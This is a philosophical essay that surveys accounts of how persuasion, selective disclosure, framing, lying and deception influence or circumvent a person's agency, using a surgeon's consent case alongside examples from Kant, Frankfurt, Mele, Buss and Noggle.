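# Influencing a person's decisions and circumventing her agency: persuasion, selective disclosure, framing and deception

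## What it means to influence someone and what it means to get around her

People influence one another's decisions by arguing, choosing their words, keeping quiet and lying. Philosophers who study these methods ask which of them work through a person's ability to decide and which get around it. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) traces this contrast back to Plato, who set dialectic, the search for truth by argument, against rhetoric. Most of the modern work uses the term "manipulation", and the first philosophical papers on what that word means date only from the 1970s.

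To influence someone, here, is to affect what she decides. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in a similarly broad way, as the extent to which one person can get another to do what she would not otherwise do. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that this definition covers argument as well as threats, trickery and physical force. The influencer is the person trying to affect the decision, and the target is the person making it.

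Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to accept an operation. Of every 100 people who have it, 10 die, 30 survive with lasting pain, and 60 survive without it. The patient has not made up her mind, and living without pain matters a good deal to her. The surgeon could do any of the following:

- set out the benefits and the risks, pain included, and argue that the operation is still her best choice;
- tell her truthfully about the benefits and the risk of death, and leave out the pain;
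- give her all the facts, but say "90 survive" rather than "10 die";
- tell her that the operation causes no lasting pain.

In a contrasting case, the surgeon makes her say yes by slipping a drug into her water. Any of these cases might end with her signing the same consent form.

### Agency, deliberation and autonomy

An agent is someone who can decide what to do and act on the decision. Deliberation is the thinking by which she decides what to believe or do, and her rational capacities are the abilities she uses to deliberate. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) lists four: assessing and revising one's beliefs by basic logic, weighing options against one's beliefs, values and preferences, adjusting these in response to new information, and acting on one's judgment about what one has most reason to do. The patient uses all four if she questions the survival figure,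 weighs the chance of a cure against the chance of pain, thinks again after talking to a second doctor, and then signs or refuses.

Autonomy means governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides it into the capacity to rule oneself and the independence of one's deliberation and choice from manipulation by others. Philosophers usually explain the capacity through competency and authenticity conditions. Competency conditions require rational thought, self-control and freedom from disabling illness or systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense her own, which on many accounts means that she can reflect on them and endorse them. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether she can do what she wants rather than whether those wants are her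 own. Autonomy can also be local. An addicted smoker may govern her life in general but have no control over her smoking, and the question about the patient likewise concerns one decision.

Neither kind of condition clearly requires true beliefs. A patient who believes her surgeon's lie can be competent and act on values that are wholly her own, yet be wrong about what she is agreeing to. Some philosophers conclude that her autonomy is intact. Others reply that a person who acts on false information cannot direct her life as she intends, or that she is not the one directing it when someone else has chosen her beliefs.

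### The surgeon's methods

Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving her reasons and evidence to judge. The surgeon who argues openly and mentions the pain is persuading rationally.

Selective disclosure means choosing which true information to give someone in order to affect what she concludes. The surgeon who doesn't mention the pain says nothing false. The practice is common enough that the political theorist Keith Dowding, whom Noggle quotes, says writers discuss restricting or affecting information more than any other form of manipulation.

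Framing is choosing between descriptions of the same facts. For 100 patients who have an operation, "90 survive" and "10 die" describe the same outcome. Yet some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear the survival rate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

Lying is different from deceiving. According to the most widely accepted definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending her to believe it. A lie need not deceive anyone, and it need not even be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, when he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out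 to be there, so the lie is true and deceives nobody about the hiding place.

Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, so a failed attempt is not deception. It does not require a false statement, or any statement. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as though for a holiday. She can also deceive with a misleading truth, a true statement made to produce a false belief. If a patient asked about pain and her surgeon replied that most people go home within a week, the reply might be a misleading truth. On the standard definition of lying, nobody can lie by omission, so a surgeon who does not mention the pain is not lying. Philosophers disagree about whether such a surgeon deceives the patient or merely keeps her ignorant.

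Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Coercion falls outside the comparison because it changes the target's options rather than her reasoning. For example, a patient who gives in to a credible threat may have judged her situation correctly. Manipulation usually means influence that seems objectionable but is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, though its definition remains in dispute.

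### Bypassing and subverting

In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Stern described manipulation as "subverting or by-passing another person's rational or moral capacities". Cohen considers this description, with its many later rewordings, the most popular account of what sets manipulation apart. Bypassing a person's rational capacities means producing a decision without engaging them, whereas subverting them means engaging them but making them work badly or towards the wrong result.

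The drug bypasses the patient's reasoning. She doesn't weigh anything or reach a conclusion, and her values make no difference to what she says. The drug would have worked just as well if she had dreaded surgery more than death. Gorin gives two examples of the same kind from other philosophers. In Harry Frankfurt's, a man called Black can control what happens in Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses. In Alfred Mele's, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash Beth, an academic, into working harder.

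The lie, by contrast, works only through the patient's reasoning. She has to understand the sentence, infer that the operation carries less risk than she feared, compare that with what she cares about and act on the result. If she did not mind pain, the lie would have no effect. A refined definition of deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying relies on the same contrast, since it requires the deceiver to cause the false belief by producing evidence for it. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he makes him believe in English vampires by drugging him or operating on his brain, but he does if he convinces him with a book that purports to prove they exist. So a drug that made the patient believe "this operation causes no pain" would not deceive her, even though it would leave her with the same false belief as the lie.

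So the lie does not bypass her rational capacities. Whether it subverts them depends on what it means for them to work badly, and Gorin distinguishes several answers.

One way to subvert someone's reasoning is to put her in a state of mind in which her capacities cannot function properly. Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law do this, because frightened citizens give safety too much weight. A drug that merely clouded the patient's judgment would also subvert her reasoning in this way, rather than bypass it. The surgeon's lie does not, because the patient stays calm and thinks clearly.

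Another answer depends on what the capacities are for. If their function is to help a person achieve her ends, given her beliefs and values, the lie is a hard case, because her decision follows from what she believes and wants but may leave her with the pain she was trying to avoid. If their function is to guide her towards whatever the reasons actually support, whether or not she knows of them, the lie looks much more like subversion, because the 30-in-100 risk is a reason against operating and the surgeon has kept it out of her deliberation. Gorin grants that, on this wider understanding, supplying defective reasons or exploiting false beliefs can fairly count as subverting the target's capacities. He still rejects Stern's formula as a whole, because he thinks people can manipulate with good reasons and sound arguments.

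Cohen disputes that every lie subverts. In his example, a grumpy man called Smith wants to avoid conversation, so he tells a passerby that he has no idea whether the street leads to the market, although he knows. Cohen holds that the passerby's capacities worked adequately and that Smith merely gave them false information to work on. That seems right as a description of the process, but it does not settle whether the lie subverts. An accountant can add up a forged column of figures correctly and still get the wrong total. Much of the disagreement about deception is over whether the sound reasoning or the false result should count.

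Framing is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists framing effects among the influences that bypass conscious attention, while Gorin treats a doctor who exploits a framing effect as impeding the patient's capacities, which is closer to subversion.

Circumvention is a broader term than either. It means getting a result from a person without her agency playing its proper part. The drug is a very clear case. Whether the other methods count as circumvention depends on what that proper part is.

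### Everyday manipulation and wholesale reprogramming

Black and Beth's dean come from the literature on free will, where "manipulation" usually means something far more drastic than a surgeon's choice of words. The manipulator reprograms all or most of a person's mental states through brain engineering, supernatural intervention or extreme indoctrination. Philosophers use these stories to test theories of freedom. Frankfurt, for instance, held roughly that a person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wants to have. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) describes neuroscientists who use a chip in Jones's brain to give him both the desire to rob a store and the desire to have that desire. Jones meets Frankfurt's condition, but many people would still hesitate to call him free. Some philosophers argue that if past events and the laws of nature fix everything we do, we are all in Jones's position.

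The surgeon's patient keeps the character, memories and values she had before the consultation, and the surgeon is trying to influence only one decision. Even the drug produces a single "yes" and changes nothing else about her, so an influence can bypass someone completely without reprogramming her.

"Bypassing" also means different things in the two literatures. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, a paper from the free will debate, discusses bypassing views that concern how a person acquired the attitudes behind her decision, and whether that process went around her control over her own mental life. Beth could fit that description and still deliberate very well about her research the morning after the brainwashing, because the psychologists bypassed her say in what she values. The surgeon's case concerns how one decision came about in a patient whose values nobody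 has altered. Intuitions about Beth are therefore a poor guide to the case of the patient who is lied to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, few philosophers have explored whether everyday manipulation takes away a little of what wholesale reprogramming takes away entirely.

### Agency and wrongness

How an influence affects the target's agency is a separate question from whether the influencer acts wrongly. People tend to confuse the two questions when they talk about "manipulation", because they mostly use the word to criticise. Noggle describes a division among theorists. Some, like Marcia Baron, think a good account of manipulation has to explain why people commonly disapprove of it. Others, like Allen Wood, prefer a purely descriptive term for a kind of influence, so that they can examine its morality separately.

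There are good reasons to ask separately whether an act bypasses someone's reason and whether it is manipulative. People smile at a clerk to get better service and dress well for a job interview. Cohen observes that these acts bypass the other person's reason and that hardly anyone calls them manipulative. Todd gives the similar case of wearing cologne on a date, and suggests that it doesn't seem manipulative partly because people who agree to a date know such tactics are part of it.

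More serious influence can be defensible too. Suppose Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner. She is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into staying away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, which presents this case, suggests that Irving does right on balance, although it would have been better to find an honest way of helping her.

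An act can also be wrong without circumventing anyone's agency. The surgeon who doesn't mention the pain may breach a duty to inform the patient, regardless of how the omission affects her reasoning. Sarah Buss argues that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive have relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. Sophie Gibert holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Either could condemn the surgeon's lie without claiming that it circumvented the patient's agency.

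Answering both questions with one definition can lead to implausible conclusions. If manipulation is any influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then the smile at the clerk is wrong too.

### How five positions sort the surgeon's options

- On the view that only influence which skips deliberation circumvents a person, the drug does so and the argument, the omission and the lie do not, while "90 survive" does so only if the wording moves the patient without any thought on her part.
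- For those who hold that deception circumvents a person by misusing her reasoning, the lie belongs with the drug, and so does any omission or choice of words by which the surgeon means to mislead her.
- If hidden influence is what circumvents a person, the open argument is acceptable and everything else is suspect, provided that the patient does not notice how the surgeon is influencing her and could not easily find out.
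- If what matters is whether the influencer cares about good reasons, the lie and the drug look bad, and even the honest argument is manipulative when the surgeon uses it only because it will work.
- On the view that no single line separates acceptable from unacceptable influence, each option needs its own verdict, which depends on such things as the surgeon's intentions, the patient's vulnerability, what she could reasonably expect from a doctor and what rights she has.

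## The view that only influence which skips deliberation circumvents a person

A patient who believes her surgeon's lie about pain still weighs the operation and could still refuse it. On the strict view, this is enough to make the decision hers, and only influence that skips her deliberation, such as a drug in her water, circumvents her agency.

Much of the view's appeal comes from comparing lies with honest mistakes. Suppose the surgeon had sincerely told the patient that the operation causes no lasting pain, because a medical journal had printed the wrong figure. Few people would say that anyone had circumvented her agency. She would have made a normal decision on bad information. When the surgeon lies, the patient hears the same claim and deliberates in the same way, so the dishonesty seems to change what the surgeon has done but not how the patient decided.

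A deceived person also keeps some defences. She can ask a second doctor, notice that the story doesn't add up, or decide that she is too frightened of surgery whatever the figures are. A liar has to allow for these responses and find a lie that suits what she cares about, while someone who could set her choice directly would not need to know what she cared about.

### Black and Beth

Harry Frankfurt invented Black for a different argument. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacks the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, watches while Jones makes up his mind, and will step in if Jones is about to choose something else. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches before that sort of choice, which warns Black. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black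 wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he had no alternative.

So a person can lose every alternative without anyone circumventing her. Whether someone circumvented her depends on how she actually came to decide, and Black, who never intervened, had no part in Jones's decision.

Frankfurt lets the reader choose what Black would do if he had to act. He might make a terrible threat, give Jones a potion, hypnotise him, or manipulate his brain and nerves directly. Any of these would serve Frankfurt's purpose, since each can leave Jones unable to do otherwise. On the strict view, the threat differs from the others. It normally gives Jones something to think about, and he gives in because he judges the penalty to be worse. The potion and the hypnosis create a compulsion that he cannot resist, and the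 brain manipulation fixes the choice itself.

Alfred Mele's Beth is the other standard case. In one version, she is a brainwashed academic. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) discusses another, in which covert manipulation turns her into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. When she later decides to hurt someone, she may deliberate as well as Manson did, so a defender of the strict view has to say that the circumvention happened earlier, when the manipulators gave her new values without any chance to consider them.

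Whether Beth is to blame is a separate dispute. Talbert argues that she could be because blame, on his account, is a response to the ill will or lack of concern that a person shows towards others, and Beth's malice is real wherever it came from. Frankfurt holds a similar view. Mele disagrees. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* describes Mele's later case of Sally, who is one of the kindest people on Earth when she goes to bed. As *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* recounts, psychologists erase her values overnight and replace them with those of a killer called Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour she has always found unpleasant, sees no good reason not to, and does it. Many people judge that Sally is not responsible for this killing, although they hold Chuck, whose values she now shares, responsible for his.

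If Talbert is right, Beth can deserve blame for acting on a motive that someone instilled by circumventing her agency. Blame is then a poor test of circumvention, which weakens one argument for the strict view. Even if a deceived patient is responsible for signing the form, the lie may still have circumvented her agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists two of the few works that connect stories like Beth's with everyday influence, Patrick Todd's *Manipulation* and a 2014 paper by Todd Long.

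### Does a controlled person decide anything?

Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a person under direct control makes no decision. Most people who discuss these cases assume that she does make one, though not freely.

In an example from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, Plum is wondering whether to kill White. Just before he starts to deliberate, a team of neuroscientists presses a button that strengthens his tendency to reason selfishly, knowing that this will lead him to choose murder. Without the button, he would not have been selfish enough to choose it. Pereboom treats what Plum then does as a real exercise of agency, but one for which Plum is not responsible.

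Buckareff compares Plum with a case of Christopher Peacocke's, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended, but the movement depends on the scientist's choice, and philosophers widely agree that the man has not acted. Buckareff thinks the same is true of Plum's decision. On his account, a person exercises agency only if she forms an intention in response to reasons and then guides the process to its end through her own responses to reasons. Plum meets the first condition because he intends to make up his mind, but he fails the second because the neuroscientists guide the process.

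In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, Alvarez raises a related objection to Frankfurt. She argues that the idea of a mechanism that makes someone perform an action he cannot avoid is inconsistent with our concept of acting. If she is right, Black could never do what the story requires.

Buckareff writes about direct control, so applying his view to lies requires an inference, which his treatment of ordinary news suggests. Pereboom observes that hearing the home team has lost can make a person reason more selfishly yet leave his agency intact. Buckareff agrees, because the person is responding to something in his surroundings and still guides his own thinking. A lie resembles news in this way, since the patient considers what the surgeon tells her and guides her own thinking about it.

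But the resemblance is incomplete, because Buckareff's explanation of the football case also relies on there being nobody who intends a specific outcome and knows that intervening will produce it. A lying surgeon does intend a specific outcome, and though surgeons usually can't be sure of getting it, one who knew the patient well enough might be. A defender of the strict view can reply that even a perfectly predictable patient assesses what she hears. That seems fair, but it means that certainty of success cannot be what makes direct control special.

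Plum's case also raises the opposite problem for the strict view, because the neuroscientists' button biases his reasoning rather than skipping it, which is closer to subverting than to bypassing. If the view covered only decisions made without any reasoning, it would imply that the neuroscientists did not circumvent Plum, which is hard to believe. Its defenders do better to say that an influence circumvents a person when it changes her decision in a way that gives her nothing to assess. This definition covers the button and a drug that merely clouds her judgment, but it still excludes a lie, which she could have doubted.

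### Buss's argument from courtship

The philosopher who has done most to separate deception from the loss of autonomy is Sarah Buss, in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005). Her opponents are followers of Kant who explain the wrong of deceiving someone by what it does to her autonomy. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, who think Buss is mistaken, reconstruct her main argument roughly like this:

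1. Someone who does what she takes to be justified in her situation acts autonomously.
2. A lie does not stop her from doing what she takes to be justified.
3. So a lie does not undermine her autonomy, and what is wrong with it must be something else.

The second step is hard to deny, since a liar depends on the target trying to make a justified choice. Most manipulation also requires a target who chooses.

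Buss's opponents might concede that a deceived person governs herself, but argue that anyone who values governing herself would still object to deception. Buss answers with the example of courtship, which Eric Cave summarises in *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*. People who are falling in love "hide their warts", as Buss more or less puts it, and show an interest in each other's family anecdotes that they will never show again. They do so because plainly arguing that one deserves to be loved is a risky way to court someone, and because early love is usually too fragile to survive complete frankness. A person who values governing herself need not want all this to stop, and if she wouldn't reject it, the value of autonomy cannot by itself condemn all manipulation and deception.

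In the courtship example, a lover's willingness to put up with some pretence may show that the pretence is harmless, but not that it leaves her autonomy untouched. Similarly, a patient's agreement to a general anaesthetic makes it permissible, but the anaesthetic still shuts down her deliberation completely. The case for the strict view therefore depends on the numbered argument, above all on its first step.

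### Columbus, pancakes and trust

Martin and Strudler argue against that first step, although they grant that a person can decide autonomously despite a good deal of error. Columbus set off believing, on the best science available to him, that he might reach India, and the decision was his own even though he was wrong.

Martin and Strudler then imagine a more drastic mistake. Scientists put your brain in a vat, where you go on believing that you choose pancakes for breakfast every morning, though there are no pancakes. They think you plainly do not choose the pancakes autonomously, however well your beliefs fit together. Their verdict hardly changes if you fell into the vat by accident and nobody meant to fool you. They conclude that the deeper a person's factual error about a choice, the less the choice expresses her preferences and her autonomy. They exempt errors that come from a reasonable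 gamble, like Columbus's, and errors that are the person's own fault. If Columbus had ignored the evidence and trusted an astrologer, he would have chosen unreasonably but autonomously.

On this principle, much ordinary deception does violate autonomy. Their main example, which Buss also discusses, is Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and his plans for their future, and then leaves her. Her error is not her fault. She takes a gamble, as anyone in love does, but he has misled her about the kind of relationship she is gambling on.

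Buss has several possible answers. The vat removes the chosen option altogether, whereas the surgeon's patient gets a real operation and a 60-in-100 chance of the result she wants. If autonomy can be lost by degrees, the vat might be a total loss and the surgeon's lie a slight one. The accidental vat also helps Buss, because if an accident damages autonomy as much as a kidnapping, the damage comes from the false belief, whether or not somebody planted it. An honest mistake by the surgeon would then reduce the patient's autonomy as much as the lie, and the special wrong of lying would still need an explanation. The exemption for fault is also odd, because a careless person and a deceived one can hold the same false belief and reason from it in the same way. It is unclear why fault should affect whose choice it was, even though it affects who should answer for the error.

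Martin and Strudler's other argument, about trust, is harder for Buss to answer. Once Cordelia trusts Johannes, she accepts what he tells her without scepticism. She in effect lets him decide for her what is true about him, and he uses this against her. This explains why it matters that a deceiver is involved. It also challenges the claim that a deceived person weighs everything for herself, since a patient who takes the surgeon's word about pain is no longer weighing that question.

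Buss could say that the patient chose to rely on the surgeon, as everyone must rely on others for most of what they believe, and that the surgeon betrayed her. Betrayal is a serious wrong whether or not it reduces anyone's autonomy. One of Martin and Strudler's own cases gives this reply some support. A soldier coming home from Iraq asks you to bring her husband to the airport without telling him why, so you invent a story, and he is delighted to find her there. You have deceived a man who trusted you, but you don't seem to have wronged him. Martin and Strudler find this puzzling, but it is less so if the wrongness of most lies depends on what the liar does with the other person's trust.

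### Unconscious motives and subliminal messages

Cave accepts that courtship is mostly innocent, but he thinks autonomy explains why some other ways of changing what people want are wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes a person's "concerns", the things she consciously favours, from her unconscious motives. "Motive manipulation" works by engaging the unconscious motives, though Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

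In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Cave's example is Ross Jeffries, a teacher of pickup techniques who appears in Neil Strauss's book *The Game*. Over dinner, Jeffries asks an uninterested waitress questions that make her recall past feelings of attraction. He links those feelings to certain gestures and objects, which he then uses to attach the feelings to himself. Cave contrasts this with a man who finds out what the waitress likes and pretends to have it. Unlike Jeffries, who does not try to give her any beliefs, the pretender gives her beliefs that would be reasons to want him if they were true.

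Cave builds his definition on this difference. He says that bypassing someone's rationality means changing her motives in a way that prevents her from changing them in response to real or apparent reasons. He notes that causing false beliefs does not count, and neither does encouraging someone to give a consideration far more weight than it deserves. He adds a moral principle, "modest motive autonomy", under which people should not undermine one another's capacity to revise their motives through reflection. Jeffries violates this principle but the lover who hides his warts does not, so Cave can answer Buss without condemning romance. Cave draws the line where the strict view does, but he still calls deception uncontroversially immoral and explains its wrongness in some other way.

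Cave also admits that the distinction he draws misses some cases. In one of them, Pat has resolved to abstain from sex with Sam for a month to think about whether to stay in the relationship. Sam smiles, touches and presses until Pat's desire overwhelms the resolution. Pat already had the desire, so Sam has not changed Pat's motives in Cave's sense. Yet most people would say that Sam got past Pat's reasoning. Cave concludes that no single account is likely to explain every such case.

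Subliminal advertising is the usual real-world example of bypassing, and its reputation comes largely from a hoax. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales in a cinema by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" on the screen for a thirtieth of a second every five seconds. The outcry led several countries to ban the practice. Cave reports that only some later studies of subliminal stimuli found any effect on motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in March 2026, describes the powers popularly credited to subliminal messages, hypnosis and conditioning as almost certainly "wildly exaggerated".

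Even when a subliminal message works, it may leave the decision to the person who sees it. In an example from Mele's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Once a day a manipulator flashes the word "snack" at him too briefly for him to notice, and he feels an urge that he can always resist. He gives in about one time in twenty. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the urge came from the message or arose in the normal way. The message bypasses Carl's reasoning when it produces the urge, but he can still think about whether to act on it. On the strict view, only the urge would clearly be a product of circumvention, and eating the snack might well be Carl's own choice.

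### What the view leaves unexplained

If the effective methods of bypassing deliberation are mostly drugs, brain surgery and methods imagined in thought experiments, the strict view applies to very little of what people do to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists ten tactics that Irving might use to change Tonya's mind, among them guilt trips, nagging, emotional blackmail and making her doubt her own judgment. None of them completely bypasses her deliberation, yet people ordinarily call them all manipulation.

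This is a decisive objection to strict bypassing as a definition of manipulation. It is weaker against strict bypassing as an account of circumvention, because a defender can agree that Irving manipulates Tonya but deny that he circumvents her agency. Patricia Greenspan offers some support for separating manipulation from circumvention. She suggests that autonomy places important limits on small-scale personal relationships but is not such a central concern in them, so part of what is wrong with manipulating a friend may not concern autonomy.

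The opposing view is that someone can fail to respect a person's capacity to deliberate without skipping it. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and includes many kinds of trickery. Similarly, a forger who passes a false cheque uses the bank's procedures for checking cheques without respecting them. Defenders of the strict view have shown that the lie needs the patient's deliberation in order to work, but not that every influence that needs her deliberation leaves her agency its proper role in the decision.

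Defenders of the strict view also have to explain why the patient's consent seems invalid once the lie comes out. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. On their view, she made the decision herself, so the surgeon can't have invalidated her consent by taking the decision away from her. The best available explanation is that she agreed to an operation without lasting pain. The surgeon knew that the planned operation was not like that, and so had no permission to perform it.

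## The view that deception circumvents a person by misusing her reasoning

On this view, an influencer can circumvent a person by using her own reasoning. The surgeon who lies about pain to get a patient's signature circumvents her agency precisely because the lie works by getting her to reason from false information. Deception is then the central case of circumvention, and the drug in the water is a cruder way of doing the same thing.

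### Kant's false promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he never will. Kant says that the man uses the lender merely as a means, because she could not possibly agree to being treated this way. An honest borrower also uses a lender as a means, so Kant's rule forbids only using a person merely as a means. Pauline Kleingeld notes that many people think it impossible to say precisely when someone breaks this rule.

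Christine Korsgaard's essay "The Right to Lie" (1986) takes "could not possibly agree" literally. The lender might have given the man the money if he had asked for a gift, but she can't agree to accept a false promise, because she doesn't know that he is offering one. If she sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift, perhaps while pretending to make a loan, and is still not accepting a false promise. To agree to something, a person has to know what is going on, which deception prevents, and have some power over it, which force prevents. Korsgaard concludes that a liar treats a person's reason as a tool, much as someone who uses physical force treats her body as one.

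The surgeon's patient is in the same position as the lender. She agreed to an operation, but she had no chance to agree to how the surgeon got her to sign.

Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, asks what a deceived person has lost. He compares three versions of a story. In the first, Al, who dislikes Clint, gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb that will kill many people. In the second, an optical illusion caused by odd lighting misleads her just as badly. In the third, Al gives her the evidence in good faith and is reasonably mistaken. Each time, Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint, who is innocent. Korsgaard says that a deceived person does not know the real end of the action and so cannot choose to contribute to it. Renzo replies that Bianca is just as ignorant of what she is doing when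 the lighting misleads her, and that everyone depends on the world for their reasons. He accepts Sarah Buss's point that a lie leaves a person no less capable of autonomous choice than an honest error does.

Korsgaard has an answer, because her test is whether Bianca could agree to what another person is doing with her, not how well her capacities are working. Odd lighting involves no other person's aim. The honest Al wants to stop a bombing, and Bianca can knowingly adopt that aim even though they are both wrong about the facts. Only the lying Al must hide his aim from her for his plan to work. Korsgaard can therefore explain why a lie differs from an honest mistake, which the strict view cannot do. But the difference she finds is in how one person treats another, and a defender of the strict view will say that it shows how Al wronged Bianca but not that she decided any less for herself.

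### Hill on benevolent lies

Unlike Kant's borrower, who lies for his own benefit, the liars in Thomas Hill's "Autonomy and Benevolent Lies" (1984) lie for the benefit of the person they deceive. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, quotes Hill's definition of a right of autonomy as a right, under certain conditions, to make one's own decisions about matters that deeply affect one's life, without certain kinds of interference. Hill counts threats, manipulation and "blocking or distorting the perception of options" as interference.

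In Hill's example, a woman is deciding whether to call her ex. Her roommate, who thinks a reunion would be bad for her, hides relevant information from her. The woman can still call, but the roommate has largely determined whether she will. Hill allows that a threat of major disaster or a more stringent right can override autonomy, but an unwise romance is rarely that serious.

Sissela Bok describes the same injury from the deceived person's point of view. She says that people who discover an important lie see that it left them unable to make their own choices using the best information available.

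Some benevolent lies do not affect any choice. For example, the police might tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know that his death was painful and horrible. Stokke suggests that the lie may still interfere with her autonomy in a broad sense, because it distorts her picture of her own life and so reduces her control over it. But this sense of autonomy is very broad, and it seems better to say that the police deceive the widow without circumventing her agency, unless she has a decision to make that depends on how he died.

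### Bad reasons disguised as good ones

Kant and Hill explain why a deceived person has a complaint, but say little about what goes wrong in her thinking. Joseph Raz describes this in *The Morality of Freedom*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation quotes. He writes that manipulation does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

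Raz's verb "pervert" needs explaining, because many influences affect how people decide without perverting anything. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may influence a smoker who learns nothing new from them. Someone who asks "How would you feel if he did that to you?" appeals to feeling at least as much as to fact.

Claudia Mills gives a more exact account in "Politics and Manipulation" (1995). She holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. He judges a reason by whether it will move the target, and a bad reason may do that better than a good one.

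Two cases in Stokke show the difference the disguise makes. In the first, from Danny Scoccia, a father pays his teenage son $50 for every random drug test he takes and passes. The money is a real reason to stay off drugs. In Stokke's variation, the father falsely tells his son that the boy's grandmother has promised to pay the $50. The son faces the same choice and may weigh it in the same way, but the promised money he counts as a reason does not exist.

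The standard literary example is Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago sets out to convince the general Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio. He drops hints and plants Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, where Cassio finds it. Othello takes the handkerchief as proof of an affair and eventually kills Desdemona. The handkerchief fits Mills's description because Iago knows it is worthless as evidence but presents it as damning.

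Iago also works Othello into a jealous rage, and Mills's account fits this part of his method less well. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, points out that someone who plays on another person's emotions may not be trying to persuade her of anything, with bad reasons or good ones.

### Noggle's ideals for belief, desire and emotion

Noggle's theory begins with the idea that people try to make their beliefs, desires and emotions meet certain ideals. To act manipulatively is to try to make someone fall further short of those ideals.

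Beliefs should be true, and a person making up her mind should consider all and only the relevant ones. A swindler who poses as a policeman to get at a woman's savings undermines the first ideal. Someone who hides the important facts among many trivial ones undermines the second, even if every word is true. So does a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation is spent on overheads and large salaries, whether or not its silence counts as deception.

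Desires should follow the person's judgement about what she has most reason to do. Noggle illustrates an attack on this ideal with a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway, though nobody had given him a reason to go there.

Emotions should fit the facts, and they should make things stand out only as much as those things matter. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He wants her to feel sympathy and so give his preference more weight than it deserves on her turn. He is not trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he wants.

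Iago leads Othello away from the ideals for belief and emotion at the same time. He gives Othello a false suspicion, keeps his attention on trifles, and stirs up a jealousy that would be appropriate only if Desdemona were unfaithful. Iago does lie outright, although Noggle says he doesn't. He claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief when Iago himself had it. But much of his influence comes from insinuation, and Noggle's theory covers both insinuation and lies.

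Noggle's account also explains why the pictures of smoking and the appeal to fellow feeling seem innocent. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener feels as sad as their situation warrants, moves the listener's emotions towards their ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". The same method could be manipulative if the speaker thought the sadness misplaced. Critics sometimes complain that Kant's followers leave no room for emotional appeals between people who respect each other. Noggle leaves ample room for them, while still holding that manipulation is an affront to a person as a rational and moral agent.

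### The Mistake Account

Noggle simplifies the theory in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. According to his own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the "Mistake Account" treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt. Pressure leads her to choose akratically, or against her own judgement about what it would be best to do. The 1996 theory already treated temptation as a way of making a person's desires fall short of the ideal for desire. The later theory uses akratic choice to explain manipulative pressure in general.

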